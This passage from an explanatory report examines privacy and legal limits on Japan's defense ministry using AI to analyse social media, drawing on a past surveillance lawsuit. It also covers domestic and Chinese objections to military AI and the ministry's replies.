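
The GSDF has monitored Japanese residents before, without AI. In 2007 the Japanese Communist Party published internal documents from a GSDF intelligence security unit, whose job was to protect the force from spying and interference. The unit had recorded the activities of people and groups who opposed sending Japanese troops to Iraq. Residents of northeastern Japan sued the state.

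In 2012 the Sendai District Court awarded five of them a total of ¥300,000. In February 2016 the Sendai High Court overturned four of the awards and left one man with ¥100,000. It found that the unit had violated his privacy by looking into his real name and workplace, which he had not made public. The court declined to order an end to the surveillance.

The ruling protects residents somewhat from being identified but much less from having their public activities recorded. A system that groups public posts by storyline would be on safer legal ground than one that links an anonymous account to a named employee. AI makes such links much easier to make. In 2004 someone had to look into the man's background, while a language model can check thousands of accounts for matching writing styles, photographs and daily schedules.

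The man won just ¥100,000, about 12 years after the surveillance, and the plaintiffs could sue only because the documents had leaked. Someone whose posts end up in a database of narratives may never know they are there, and so may never be able to sue.

The Intelligence Headquarters is a different organization from the unit in the case, and there is no evidence that either of Sakana AI's projects targets residents. But it would be hard to keep residents' posts out of social media analysis entirely. To measure how far a foreign campaign has spread in Japan, analysts have to find out who repeats it. If 100,000 posts repeat a storyline and foreign agents wrote 2,000 of them, other people wrote the remaining 98,000, and many of those people may be residents who agree with it.

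The ministry's stated limits are general. The government's guidelines for AI businesses include a principle of respecting and protecting privacy, which the ministry adopted in its 2024 policy while noting that not everything in the guidelines suited defense. The new policy requires compliance with domestic law. Japan's privacy law allows a government body to hold personal information only when it needs the information for its legal duties. Defense is a broad duty, though, and in the Iraq case the state argued that the unit's work was necessary to protect the GSDF.

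Two other limits do not prevent the ministry from reading residents' open social media posts. The Intelligence Headquarters trial may use only public information, but that includes these posts. ATLA has ruled out manipulating public opinion in Digital Recipe's project, but this restricts only what the ministry publishes. It is unconfirmed whether the ministry has a specific rule about residents' posts.

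The analysis could still be useful under such a rule. The software could remove account names before grouping the posts, since an analyst can study a storyline without knowing who repeated it. Analysts could then ask to see the name behind an account only if they had evidence that a foreign organization ran it, and an outside inspector could review those requests.

### The objections and the replies

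Japanese critics and Chinese media have objected to military AI in general and to the government's plans for the SDF's command system. None of the critics cited here mentions the March commission, and it is unconfirmed whether anyone has publicly criticized that contract. Several of the Japanese objections come from reports by CCTV, which has an interest in choosing the harshest critics.

A *Tokyo Shimbun* editorial of September 5, 2026, which CCTV summarized, comes closest to a direct objection from Japanese civil society. The newspaper argued that using AI to find targets for large-scale missile attacks could not be called "minimum" force. It pointed to reports that a mistake by an American AI system may have led to the bombing of a school in Minab, Iran. CCTV later described the mistake as a fact.

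The ministry replies that people will make the decisions and that its AI must comply with humanitarian law. It also argues in its 2025 guideline that weapons with some autonomy can reduce human error if people remain involved. Better identification could spare a school that a tired officer would have mistaken for a barracks. But the editorial concerns the amount of force, and software that finds 1,000 targets makes a much larger attack possible, even if it identifies each one correctly.

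Mikishi Daimon, a Communist lawmaker, criticized the government's plan to buy military AI. According to CCTV, he warned that the software itself would not be bound by Japan's exclusively defense-oriented policy and could carry out a preemptive attack. The law binds the people who use a weapon, so the ministry can answer that Article 9 applies to the software's users, just as it applies to soldiers with rifles. That answer works only if people really make the decisions. It would not help much if an officer had to deal with 30 reports an hour, because the officer may not have time to judge each one.

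Daimon's party also objects to the wider policy behind contracts like Sakana AI's. Its newspaper, *Shimbun Akahata*, criticized the ministry's 2026 white paper for strengthening the arms industry and the military "mobilization" of universities. Many researchers share the concern about universities. In 2017 the Science Council of Japan, which represents the country's scientists, reaffirmed its earlier statements against military research and criticized an ATLA funding program for excessive government involvement. ATLA replies that its basic research program leaves researchers free, but that assurance does not cover the March commission, where DISTI is the customer. Sakana AI, however, is a private company that entered the defense business by choice.

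Akira Kimura, an emeritus professor at Kagoshima University, told CCTV that the three security documents are unconstitutional, that the cabinet adopted them on its own, and that the planned revision would make them more aggressive. Kimura also expects large tax increases to pay for the buildup. The government considers its policy constitutional. Parliament still votes on the defense budget each year, which gives lawmakers a say over the money, but a budget vote is poorly suited to deciding how an officer should check an AI report.

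Chinese criticism focuses on Japan's intentions. Knews, a Shanghai news outlet, put "hidden ambition" in its headline about Japan's plan to use domestic AI in the SDF's command system, but the article mostly repeats a *Yomiuri Shimbun* report and offers no evidence of one. Meng Mingming, a researcher at the state-run Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, gave a fuller argument on CCTV, saying that Japan planned to start with robots in uncontroversial jobs such as search and rescue, which would make it easier to arm them later. Meng also warned of an arms race and a greater risk of accidental war.

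Japan replies that it needs machines because it is running out of recruits, and that China is also developing military AI. China's record weakens its complaint about an arms race, but the concern about later uses remains, because a model that can write "three trucks, stationary, east bank" for a scout can write the same sentence for a missile crew. The ministry could answer Meng's argument, and much of the Japanese criticism, by requiring a new legal review whenever a unit wants to use the model for a more dangerous job than the one ATLA approved.
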